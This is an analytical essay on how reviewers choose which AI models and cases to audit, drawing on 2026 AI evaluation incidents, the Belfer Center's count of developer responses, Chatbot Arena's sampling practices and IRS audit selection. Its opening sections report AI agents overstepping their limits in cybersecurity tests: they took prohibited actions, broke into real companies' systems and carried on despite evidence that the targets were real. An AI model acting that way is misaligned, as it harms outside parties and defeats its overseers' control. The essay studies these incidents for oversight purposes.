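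Google waited longer. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), the company heard about the incidents at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them about seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. A researcher who counted flags in August would have found one against Meta and none against Google, although both companies already knew about their cases.

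UK AISI's discovery was separate from this chain. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test that had begun on 25 July, and they stopped it within about an hour. OpenAI's news may have made everyone more watchful that week, but AISI credits its ordinary monitoring for the discovery, so some of the summer's cases would probably have come out anyway.

The search reached so many companies partly because they shared a testing firm. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* suggests that such sharing is common. When the firm made a mistake that affected several of them, it could warn them all. A developer that used a different firm, or tested only in-house, would not have received that warning, so its clean record may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody searched.

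The searches were also mostly internal, so most of them don't count as audits. The disclosures did bring in outside reviewers, but only for the organisations that had disclosed the most. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks and with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI also planned a review by METR. Neither Sabin's report on Google nor Osmonbekov's on Meta mentions an outside investigation. So although knowledge of the problem spread across the industry, METR, one of the few qualified reviewers, was directed to organisations already flagged.

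METR has good reasons to accept, since Anthropic offered access that few companies give. But the arrangement could discourage disclosure. A developer that searches harder will find and publish more incidents, and so face more scrutiny, while one that says nothing until a newspaper calls will appear to have a better record in the meantime.

### A fault in the test or in the model

Before returning to a flagged system, reviewers have to decide whether the model or something else, such as the test, was at fault. Irregular argued that its episode revealed nothing notable about any particular model. It had left internet access open by mistake and had unknowingly given a fictional target the name of a real site, whose security was so poor that most frontier models could have broken in. On that view, the system to audit again is Irregular's test environment, and the four flags, one each for OpenAI,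 Anthropic, Meta and Google, would mostly reflect the same fault.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested, from more than one developer, tried to cheat at least sometimes in the cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating here means taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited.

But models given the same opportunity did not behave alike. AISI ran seven models 122 times in the evaluation that went wrong:

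| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in about 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 percent. The runs were not independent. Some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the true difference between the models could be much smaller. AISI also says that errors in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. Even so, the results would give a reviewer who could do only one audit a better reason to pick Mythos 5 than an earlier flag alone. The comparison is informative because AISI gave flagged and unflagged models the same task, which the first CAISI evaluation did not do for Chinese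 models.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis after re-examining the incidents involving its models. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend). The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they repeated this in their written reasoning. By September Anthropic had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 mostly kept going even when the replay made it clearer that the systems might be real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

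The second look also found another incident, in a group of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. Staff came across them in August because they were assembling records for METR's outside review, which had not yet properly begun. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further cases of similar severity.

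### The Belfer Center's count of responses

A November 2026 study from Harvard University's Belfer Center casts doubt on the idea that a flagged fault needs no second audit once the developer knows about it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

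Of these, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response by the company on public record, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

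The 86 percent measures missing public evidence, not the share of faults that companies ignored. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company may repair a fault quietly because an announcement would tell attackers where to look or expose the company to lawsuits. It may also include the repair in its next model without explaining why, or it may have found the fault first and see no reason to credit anyone else.

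Two earlier cases show how this can happen. Face++ seemed the least responsive in public after Gender Shades, yet improved the most. On the cybersecurity tests, Sabin quotes Irregular as saying in September that it had resolved all known issues weeks before. In the meantime, Google's public record showed neither the incidents nor the fix.

The study shows only that companies publicly answered 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 percent. The share they repaired could be anywhere from about 14 percent to nearly all, or even lower if some announced safeguards don't work. Testing the models again would narrow that range much more than further searches of company websites.

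Retesting even a modest sample of the 154 unanswered findings would be informative. Suppose reviewers chose 30 at random, repeated the original tests, and could still reproduce 12 of the faults. They would estimate that 40 percent of the 154 faults remained, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 56 percent. That would rule out both the possibility that developers had quietly fixed nearly all the faults and the possibility that they had fixed almost none. Some of the models will have been withdrawn by now, and reviewers should report those separately, because withdrawing a model removes the fault without showing that its successor is any better.

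The study's figures cover findings and responses, so they don't show whether the 449 reports kept covering developers that had already been flagged. They do give a reason other than reputation for reviewing a flagged system again. If the public record doesn't show whether a serious fault still exists, users of that system know which question to ask but are otherwise in nearly the same position as users of a system nobody has tested.

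### When a return visit is worth it

Repeating an audit takes little work if the first reviewers kept their test, and it can measure change, which a first audit cannot. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and found that the model took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The company was cautious about how well a simulation predicts real behaviour, and it was grading its own products. But if the figures are right, its later models had improved a lot and still had the fault, which nobody could have learned from the original finding or a press release about repairs.

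On 28 September UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A reviewer who treated OpenAI as already examined after July would have missed this. AISI seems more likely to have chosen Astra because it was new than because OpenAI had already been flagged. Most of the unsanctioned actions in July had come from Anthropic's model, so a reviewer who strictly followed the record would have started there.

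Retests are less conclusive when a fault is rare. Irregular said its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, a retest of 1,000 runs would produce no incidents about 90 percent of the time, even if the developer had fixed nothing. Reviewers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. For such rare faults, they would do better to recreate the circumstances of the original incident, as Anthropic did, than to repeat the whole evaluation.

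The benefit of a retest also depends on what the developer has already said. If the developer admits that a fault remains, another test puts pressure on it but reveals little, and the time would be better spent on a model nobody has examined. If the developer claims a repair or says nothing, a retest can show whether the fault remains. For the Belfer Center's findings, reviewers could start with the most serious of the 154 that have no public response, then check a few of the 25 that do. If reviewers skipped the 25 altogether, companies could avoid a second audit just by announcing a repair.

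Reviewers can also rerun the earlier test on an unflagged competitor, as the face-analysis researchers did. If CAISI had included Qwen and Kimi in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it would have learned then whether DeepSeek was unusual.

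## Chatbot Arena: human raters who do not choose what they rate

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI chatbots, do not choose which models they rate, unlike the organisations that tested DeepSeek. A visitor types a question and sees two answers side by side, from models labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for the better answer, or clicks "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models between April 2023 and January 2024. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, and by June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes.

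A vote measures which answer a person prefers, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the site overlooks safety. The site is still a useful case because a rule picks the system for the reviewer. This protocol-assigned review differs from the choice-based review in most of the audits so far. Voters cannot crowd around a famous model, and because they don't know whose answers they are reading, they cannot read its answers with special care, as Merton's scientists did with eminent authors. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' standards, uses Arena data partly for this reason. If votes still pile up on a few models, the cause must be the rule that draws the pairs or the number of models each developer enters.

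The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score. If two chatbots have scores a and b, then

chance that the first beats the second = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two chatbots that raters have never compared directly can still be ranked if a chain of comparisons with other chatbots connects them. To estimate the scores, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by the chance that the site would show that pair, the same correction that Ensign and colleagues applied to patrols. Appearing ten times as often therefore makes a chatbot's score more precise without raising it, which removes the direct feedback found in the urn model.

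### A rule that favours neglected models

Chiang and colleagues proposed showing each pair of models with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)).

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and v is the variance of those votes. √(v/n) measures the uncertainty in the pair's win rate, so the formula gives the amount by which one more vote would reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose voters have compared two established models, A and B, 900 times, and each of them with a newcomer, C, 100 times. If v is the same for all pairs, it cancels out. The weight for A and B is 1/30 − 1/√901, or about 0.0000185. For each pair with C it is 1/10 − 1/√101, or about 0.000496, which is 27 times as large.

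| Pair | Votes so far | Chance of the next vote under the rule | Chance if proportional to past votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 900 | 2% | 82% |
| A and C | 100 | 49% | 9% |
| B and C | 100 | 49% | 9% |

Under the rule, C appears in 98 percent of the next battles (the site's name for these comparisons), and A and B in 51 percent each. If each pair's chance were proportional to its past votes, as under Price's rule, C would appear in only 18 percent, and A and B in 91 percent each. A pair with four times as many votes as another is about one eighth as likely to be chosen next, so the rule works against cumulative advantage and any imbalance shrinks.

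Close contests also get more votes. Given equal numbers of past votes, the formula makes a pair that splits voters evenly about 1.7 times as likely to appear as a pair in which one model wins 90 percent of the time. The method in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) also gives more votes to models that are hard to tell apart.

In a simulation fitted to 213,576 real votes, Chiang and colleagues found that estimating win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with their pairing rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The saving was much smaller for the scores behind the ranking, which took 16,400 votes with their rule and 17,200 with random pairing. A site that paired models at random would therefore lose little accuracy in its ranking.

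The best sampling rule also depends on what people want to know. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a rule that favoured models still in contention for first place identified the best model 52 percent of the time, against 38 percent for uniform sampling. Extra votes for leading models can therefore be sound if the aim is to find the best model, but they are less helpful for assessing a mid-ranked one.

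### Who received the votes

In practice, neglected models did not receive most of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data from several sources, covering about 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. Much of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones, and discloses this interest in the paper.

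The estimates of each developer's share come from the site's published battle counts between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had an estimated 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. The next table divides the 243 models by type of licence. "Open-weight" models have more restrictive licences than "open-source" ones. The number of proprietary models is the total minus these two groups.

| | Models | Share of the total | Average share per model |
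|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model had about 1.4 times as many battles as the average open-weight model, a much smaller difference than comparing two companies with 83 models suggests.

Google and OpenAI's share partly reflects how many models they entered. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues observed about 66 public models, 15 from Google and nine from OpenAI. If every model had been equally likely to appear, Google would have had 23 percent of appearances and OpenAI 14 percent. Google's actual share was slightly below 23 percent, and OpenAI's was well above 14 percent. This is only a rough check because the model counts and the actual shares cover different periods, but it suggests that Google's share was due more to the number of models it entered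 than to favourable sampling of its public models.

The shares may understate the fraction of users' questions that the two companies received. Each battle involves two models, so a company with a fifth of all appearances could have received up to two fifths of the questions. The published counts also seem to leave out battles with unreleased models.

### New, leading and unreleased models

To measure current sampling rates, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site in early 2025. The script asked each model who had made it. The answers identified many unreleased models and kept the script's votes out of the ranking, because the site discards votes when a model reveals its identity. For each model, they then calculated the share of a day's battles in which it appeared.

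The highest daily rate for any model was 34 percent at both Google and OpenAI, 22 percent at xAI and 18 percent at Meta, compared with about 3 percent at Reka, a small startup, and at Allen AI, a non-profit research institute. These peaks exaggerate the differences because they come from daily samples of only 100 to 200 battles, and because a company with many models has more chances of a high reading than a company with one. OpenAI's peak was 34 battles out of 100, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 44 percent. A rate of 3 percent isn't necessarily unfair, since equal treatment would put each model in 3.3 percent of battles if 60 models were active.

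Singh and colleagues explain that the site gave extra weight to new models and to those in the top ten, and the peaks reflect this. OpenAI's peak was for GPT-4.5 on the day after its release, and Google's was for an unreleased model code-named enigma.

But novelty can't fully explain how often a model appears. On 19 March 2025 the script collected 151 battles. An unreleased Meta model appeared in 27 of them, while OLMo 2 32B, which Allen AI had released that month, appeared in five. Both were new, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The daily samples don't show why the site treated them differently.

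Unreleased models add to a developer's share of the questions because the site counts each one as new. They also leave fewer battles for public models. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found none from an academic laboratory. When Cohere entered private variants for the study, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three.

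The site also decides when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues report that 205 of the 243 public models had "silently" dropped to almost no battles by spring 2025, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The paper's breakdown by licence implies that about 38 of the 205 were on the official list, which leaves about 167 retired without notice. About 20 percent of proprietary models remained active, compared with 11 or 12 percent of other models.

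Correcting for sampling rates cannot fix a retired model's score, because that score depends on the questions people asked while the model was active. Non-English questions rose from 24 percent of the total in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025, so an early model that was unusually good at Russian would have received few questions in Russian. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Retiring one of the models before the mix of tasks changed gave a different ranking from keeping all four. The simulation shows that retiring a model can change a ranking, but not how many real rankings have been affected.

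### From votes to better models

A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every question the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers may have to rely on public data or ask the site for a 20 percent sample. This could create a loop in which a successful model gets extra battles, its developer learns more about what voters ask, and the developer's next model does better with the same voters. The score's correction for sampling rates would not stop this, because the advantage comes from a real change in the model.

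Singh and colleagues tested the last step by training three versions of a small Cohere model. Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection. Each version then answered the 500 difficult questions from Arena users in a test called ArenaHard, and another AI model, GPT-4o, compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
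|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent, while general knowledge fell slightly, if at all. This is good evidence that Arena data help a model with Arena-style questions, but weaker evidence that the companies with the most votes have a large advantage, because the experiment compared some Arena data with none.

Most of the gain also came from the first 50,000 or so examples, which were 30 percent of the roughly 166,000 that each version trained on. They raised the win rate by 19 points, and another 67,000 or so added only seven. A developer with no votes of its own could probably get much of the benefit from the roughly 106,000 battles that the site has published with their questions. However, recent questions may be more useful than old ones, because in Cohere's records 7.3 percent of the questions from December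 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Meta's Llama 4 suggests that tailoring a model to voters can raise its score on the real leaderboard. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version performed significantly worse when Meta submitted it. This doesn't show that Meta used Arena data to customise its entry.

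Nobody has yet tested the whole loop, in which a high rank brings a model extra votes and those votes help its developer improve. Because the top ten models get extra weight, researchers could compare developers of tenth-ranked and eleventh-ranked models, much as narrow winners and losers of Dutch research grants have been compared. If the tenth-ranked group later improved more, the extra votes would be the likely reason. There may be too few such cases for a firm answer, and large developers often have other models in the top ten anyway.

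### The platform's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer may test as many public or private models as it likes if the site has capacity, and that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. It argued that large laboratories submit more models because they build more. By LMArena's count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is a strong answer to the claim that the site reserved private testing for a few favourites, though smaller developers may not have known how much testing they could ask for.

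LMArena also objected that open models had 40.9 percent of the battles, and that a figure of 8.8 percent left out open-weight models such as Llama. The open-weight and open-source shares in the table above add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

Singh and colleagues argue that private testing inflates a developer's score when it tests many variants and publishes only the best, partly because the winner was lucky. They give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation: about 100 points with ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

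Both sides can be right, depending on how much the variants differ. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If a developer tests 50 equally good variants, the best score will be about 14 points too high on average, and fresh votes will remove the excess. Suppose instead that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner will then score about 47 points above the average variant, with about 43 of those points due to a real difference and only four due to luck. LMArena is therefore right that most of a large gain reflects a model that voters prefer. But a developer that can test only one variant cannot pick the best of several.

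In a trial, Cohere submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise until more votes come in.

LMArena dismissed the 112 percent gain as irrelevant to its leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. That objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6 percent correlation with the site's human rankings, so some of the gain would probably carry over. LMArena also argued, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive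 thing". This is reasonable if the goal is to satisfy voters, but less reassuring to anyone who uses the ranking as a guide to general quality.

In its reply, LMArena confirmed that it "upsampled" the best models, whoever made them, to improve its users' experience. People visit the site partly to try the best chatbots for free, and fewer might come if most answers were poor. That is an understandable reason to depart from a rule that sends votes where they are most informative. Singh and colleagues had seen no evidence that the site was using that rule.

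### Sampling and disclosure in 2026

The site has since adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, the site publicly lists every model retired from battles. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, the score counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. But developers may still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw any they choose. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

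The April policy describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments such as "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". Arena removed that example from a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which mentions only leaderboard integrity and user experience. Neither version gives the size of the adjustments. Every battle must include a public model, and at least 20 percent of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models could therefore appear in up to 80 percent of battles and make up to 40 percent of all appearances.

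Outsiders now have more reason to want the actual rates, because LMArena earns money from the kind of company it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025 to customers that include AI laboratories, and by June 2026 the service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Daily counts of each model's appearances would let others check whether LMArena favours its customers, which the sales alone don't show.

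Arena assigned the pairs, so voters did not choose which models they rated. Arena also set the sampling rates, and developers decided how many models to enter. New and successful models received extra votes, but neither version of the policy mentions adverse findings. Such findings may soon matter to sampling because Arena now produces flags as well as votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, on 8 October 2026 the site introduced an Alignment Index that measures unauthorised actions and deception by AI agents. Arena could show a flagged model more often to learn about the fault, or less often to protect its users. Researchers could tell which it had done if it published the sampling rates.

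## Tax audits: selection by score, with some cases drawn by lot

Unlike Arena, tax authorities choose whom to audit mainly by the errors they expect to find. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received about 148 million individual returns for 2014. It picked about 780,000 of them for audit, roughly one in 190, mostly because something about them suggested an error. It also drew about 14,000 at random. The random audits reveal errors the IRS would miss if it audited only the returns it already suspected.

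### Training a risk score

One of the scores the IRS uses to pick returns for audit is the Discriminant Function, or DIF. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis. This method uses returns that auditors have already checked to find the weighted combination of reported figures that best separates those with large errors from the rest. The IRS then applies the same weights to new returns, and a high score makes an audit more likely.

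The hundreds of thousands of returns that the IRS picks for audit each year would make a poor training set for a score. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers claim large deductions, another 1,000 rent out a room, and 200 in each group underpay. If auditors have only ever checked the first group, their records contain 200 underpayments from people with deductions and none from landlords, so a score fitted to those records would have no examples of bad rental returns. More audits of the first group would make the score better at ranking that group, but no better at ranking landlords.

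A few audits of landlords might not help either. If the IRS checked only landlords whose neighbours had reported them, most of those audits might find an error, and the score would rate all landlords as high-risk. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the true answer is known only for cases that someone chose to check. It can produce the same runaway loop as in predictive policing.

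The IRS avoids the problem by training DIF on the random audits alone. According to Henderson and colleagues, it does not use the results of its other audits in this score or in the estimate of how much individuals underreport.

Selected audits have another defect as training data. The IRS does about 70 percent of its audits by mail, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply, it generally disallows the claim. The record then shows an error, even though the taxpayer may only have failed to open the letter. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, advised the IRS to leave out these default cases when it calculates how often audits find nothing. Reviewers of AI models could make a similar mistake if they recorded a developer's refusal to answer as a fault in its model.

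### A shrinking random sample

The IRS conducts the random audits through its National Research Program. In the program's traditional form, the IRS sorted returns into groups by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then drew some at random from each group. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time), measure wrongly paid credits, and update its selection models.

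The sample is much smaller than it used to be, as GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS dropped its traditional method after 2019 and now uses machine-learning models to divide up the returns. Of the 4,000 returns in the sample, it draws only 1,500 at random from groups that together cover the whole population. It picks the other 2,500 from returns that seem likely to need a large correction. The part of the sample that covers everyone has fallen by almost 90 percent since 2015, which in a simple random sample would make the margin of error about three times as wide. The sample once included more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low and middle earners, and now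 includes fewer than 500.

To make up for the smaller sample, the IRS is exploring ways to combine the random audits with its ordinary ones. This could work if the IRS knew each return's chance of selection and no return's chance was zero. Otherwise the selective labels problem would recur.

Random selection also can't reveal an error that examiners don't recognise. GAO reports that the IRS's adjustment for undetected errors nearly doubled its estimate of individual underreporting for 2014–2016, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot study, two groups of examiners looked at the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues. Weak tests would limit a random sample of AI models in the same way.

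The results are also late. Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest projection, a gap of $696 billion for 2022, relies on sampled audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. An update was due in autumn 2025. It had not appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion is the part of the gap that the IRS never expects to collect. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that reliable data on a new tax deduction for overtime would not arrive before the deduction expires at the end of 2028. A delay like that would make a random programme almost useless for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

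The IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Treasury's inspector general, as cited by CFO Brew. New audits of individuals fell by 30 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. These figures don't show whether the IRS also cut the random sample, but random audits are easy to cut when staff are short because they bring in less money per case than targeted ones.

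### A rule that cannot see race

A selection rule can concentrate audits on a group without using information about who belongs to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race.

The researchers didn't know it either, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One weights each return by that probability:

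audit rate for black taxpayers = sum of (probability × audited) / sum of probabilities.

Here "audited" is 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise. The rate for everyone else weights each taxpayer by one minus the probability that they are black. A taxpayer with a probability of 0.5 counts half towards each group, which mixes the two groups and makes the gap look too small. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. This tends to make the gap look too large, because the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a taxpayer is black may also be associated with lower incomes, and some low-income groups are audited more. Elzayn and colleagues checked the direction of both errors using about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina whose race appeared in voter records.

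The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Under the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Roughly 70 percent arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. The IRS chose three quarters of its audits of claimants through a largely automated programme called the Dependent Database, which looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to.

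Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits, where the true errors are known, to test whether that aim was responsible. They treated the credit claimants in this sample as the whole population and simulated auditing 1.45 percent of them under different selection rules.

| How the rule chooses credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
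| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment, with perfect foresight | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in simulated audit rates reverses when the rule selects returns by total unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify, which leads to a large correction to the credit. The claimants who owed the most were disproportionately non-Black people with hidden business income. This is strong evidence that the choice of which fault to look for causes much of the disparity, though the simulation can only approximate the IRS's actual algorithm, which is confidential.

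The IRS has a reason to target overclaimed credits, because such audits are cheap. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with about $23 for any other claimant. If the IRS targeted all unpaid tax instead, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. The average underpayment among the selected returns would rise only from $5,952 to $10,164. With the same budget, the IRS could do about a tenth as many audits and would have to find around $61,000 in each to match the present total. The fairer rule would therefore probably yield less unpaid tax per dollar spent.

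AI reviewers face a similar choice. Anyone can easily test a model with a standard set of harmful requests, but testing how an agent behaves over several days takes much more work. A rule that ranked models by failures on the easier test could keep sending reviewers to the same few developers, even if it ignored developers' names, and leave faults that are harder to test for unexamined in all models.

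### Productive audits and an honest estimate

The IRS runs its targeted and random audits separately, so most of its audits add nothing to its estimate of the tax gap, and the random ones are a poor way to collect money. Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, tried to use one set of audits for both purposes. They gave risky returns a higher chance of selection, left every return with some chance, and then corrected for the unequal chances when estimating the tax gap.

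The correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which also underlies the weighting of patrol findings described earlier. If yᵢ is the error in case i and pᵢ is its chance of selection, then

estimated total = sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over the cases selected.

Over many draws, a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection comes up a tenth of the time and counts ten times when it does. Its average contribution is therefore exactly yᵢ, which makes the estimate unbiased.

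Henderson and colleagues call their method Adaptive Bin Sampling. A statistical model first predicts the underpayment on each return. A formula turns the predictions into weights, and a setting controls whether the weights are nearly equal or strongly favour the riskiest returns. The method then sorts returns with similar weights into bins. To choose a return, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average weight, then picks a return from that bin at random. An optional minimum chance for each bin prevents any single finding from counting for too much.

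The method was tested on random audits from 2006 to 2014 by choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and repeating the process 20 times.

| How the 600 returns were chosen | Tax found over the period | Bias in the population estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| About 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
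| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced revenue by about 5 percent, which was within the margin of error, and cut the bias by more than half. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost removed the bias for a similar loss of revenue. Purely random selection found less than a third as much tax. It also more often put people who had done little or nothing wrong through a long examination, since 53 percent of its audits led to a change of less than $200, compared with 37 to 38 percent for Adaptive Bin Sampling.

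Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often need an unbiased estimate. But in any one year, the biased estimate may be closer to the truth. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 10 percent for the method that draws a tenth of its cases at random and about 25 percent for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. If errors are independent from year to year, averaging over many years reduces the spread but not the bias, but Adaptive Bin Sampling would need about 15 years to become more accurate. AI reviewers don't have 15 years, so they may do better to combine a model's predictions with a modest random sample. They would still need the random sample to measure the predictions' bias.

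Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions did surprisingly well on revenue, partly because yearly changes in the returns and errors in the predictions unintentionally varied the cases selected. Henderson and colleagues warn that this might not happen with a larger population and budget.

### Seven reviews by record and three by lot

Reviewers can try the same approach on AI models. Suppose 100 models are in use, seven of them already have flags, and reviewers can examine ten per round. They examine the seven flagged models and three drawn by lot from the other 93.

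Each unflagged model has a 3/93, or 3.2 percent, chance of review in a given round. Over 20 rounds, its chance of at least one review is

1 − (90/93)²⁰ = 48%.

Drawing some cases by lot would give about 45 of the 93 models a review within the 20 rounds, when otherwise none of them would get one. No developer could then rule out a review of its model.

Suppose that in one round the reviewers find faults in five of the seven flagged models and in one of the three drawn by lot from the other 93. The flagged models were certain to be reviewed, so each faulty one counts once. The faulty model drawn by lot had a 3/93 chance of being reviewed, so it counts 31 times. The estimate is 5 + 31 = 36 faulty models among the 100. The 60% fault rate among the reviewed models can't be applied to all 100, because flagged models were more likely to be reviewed.

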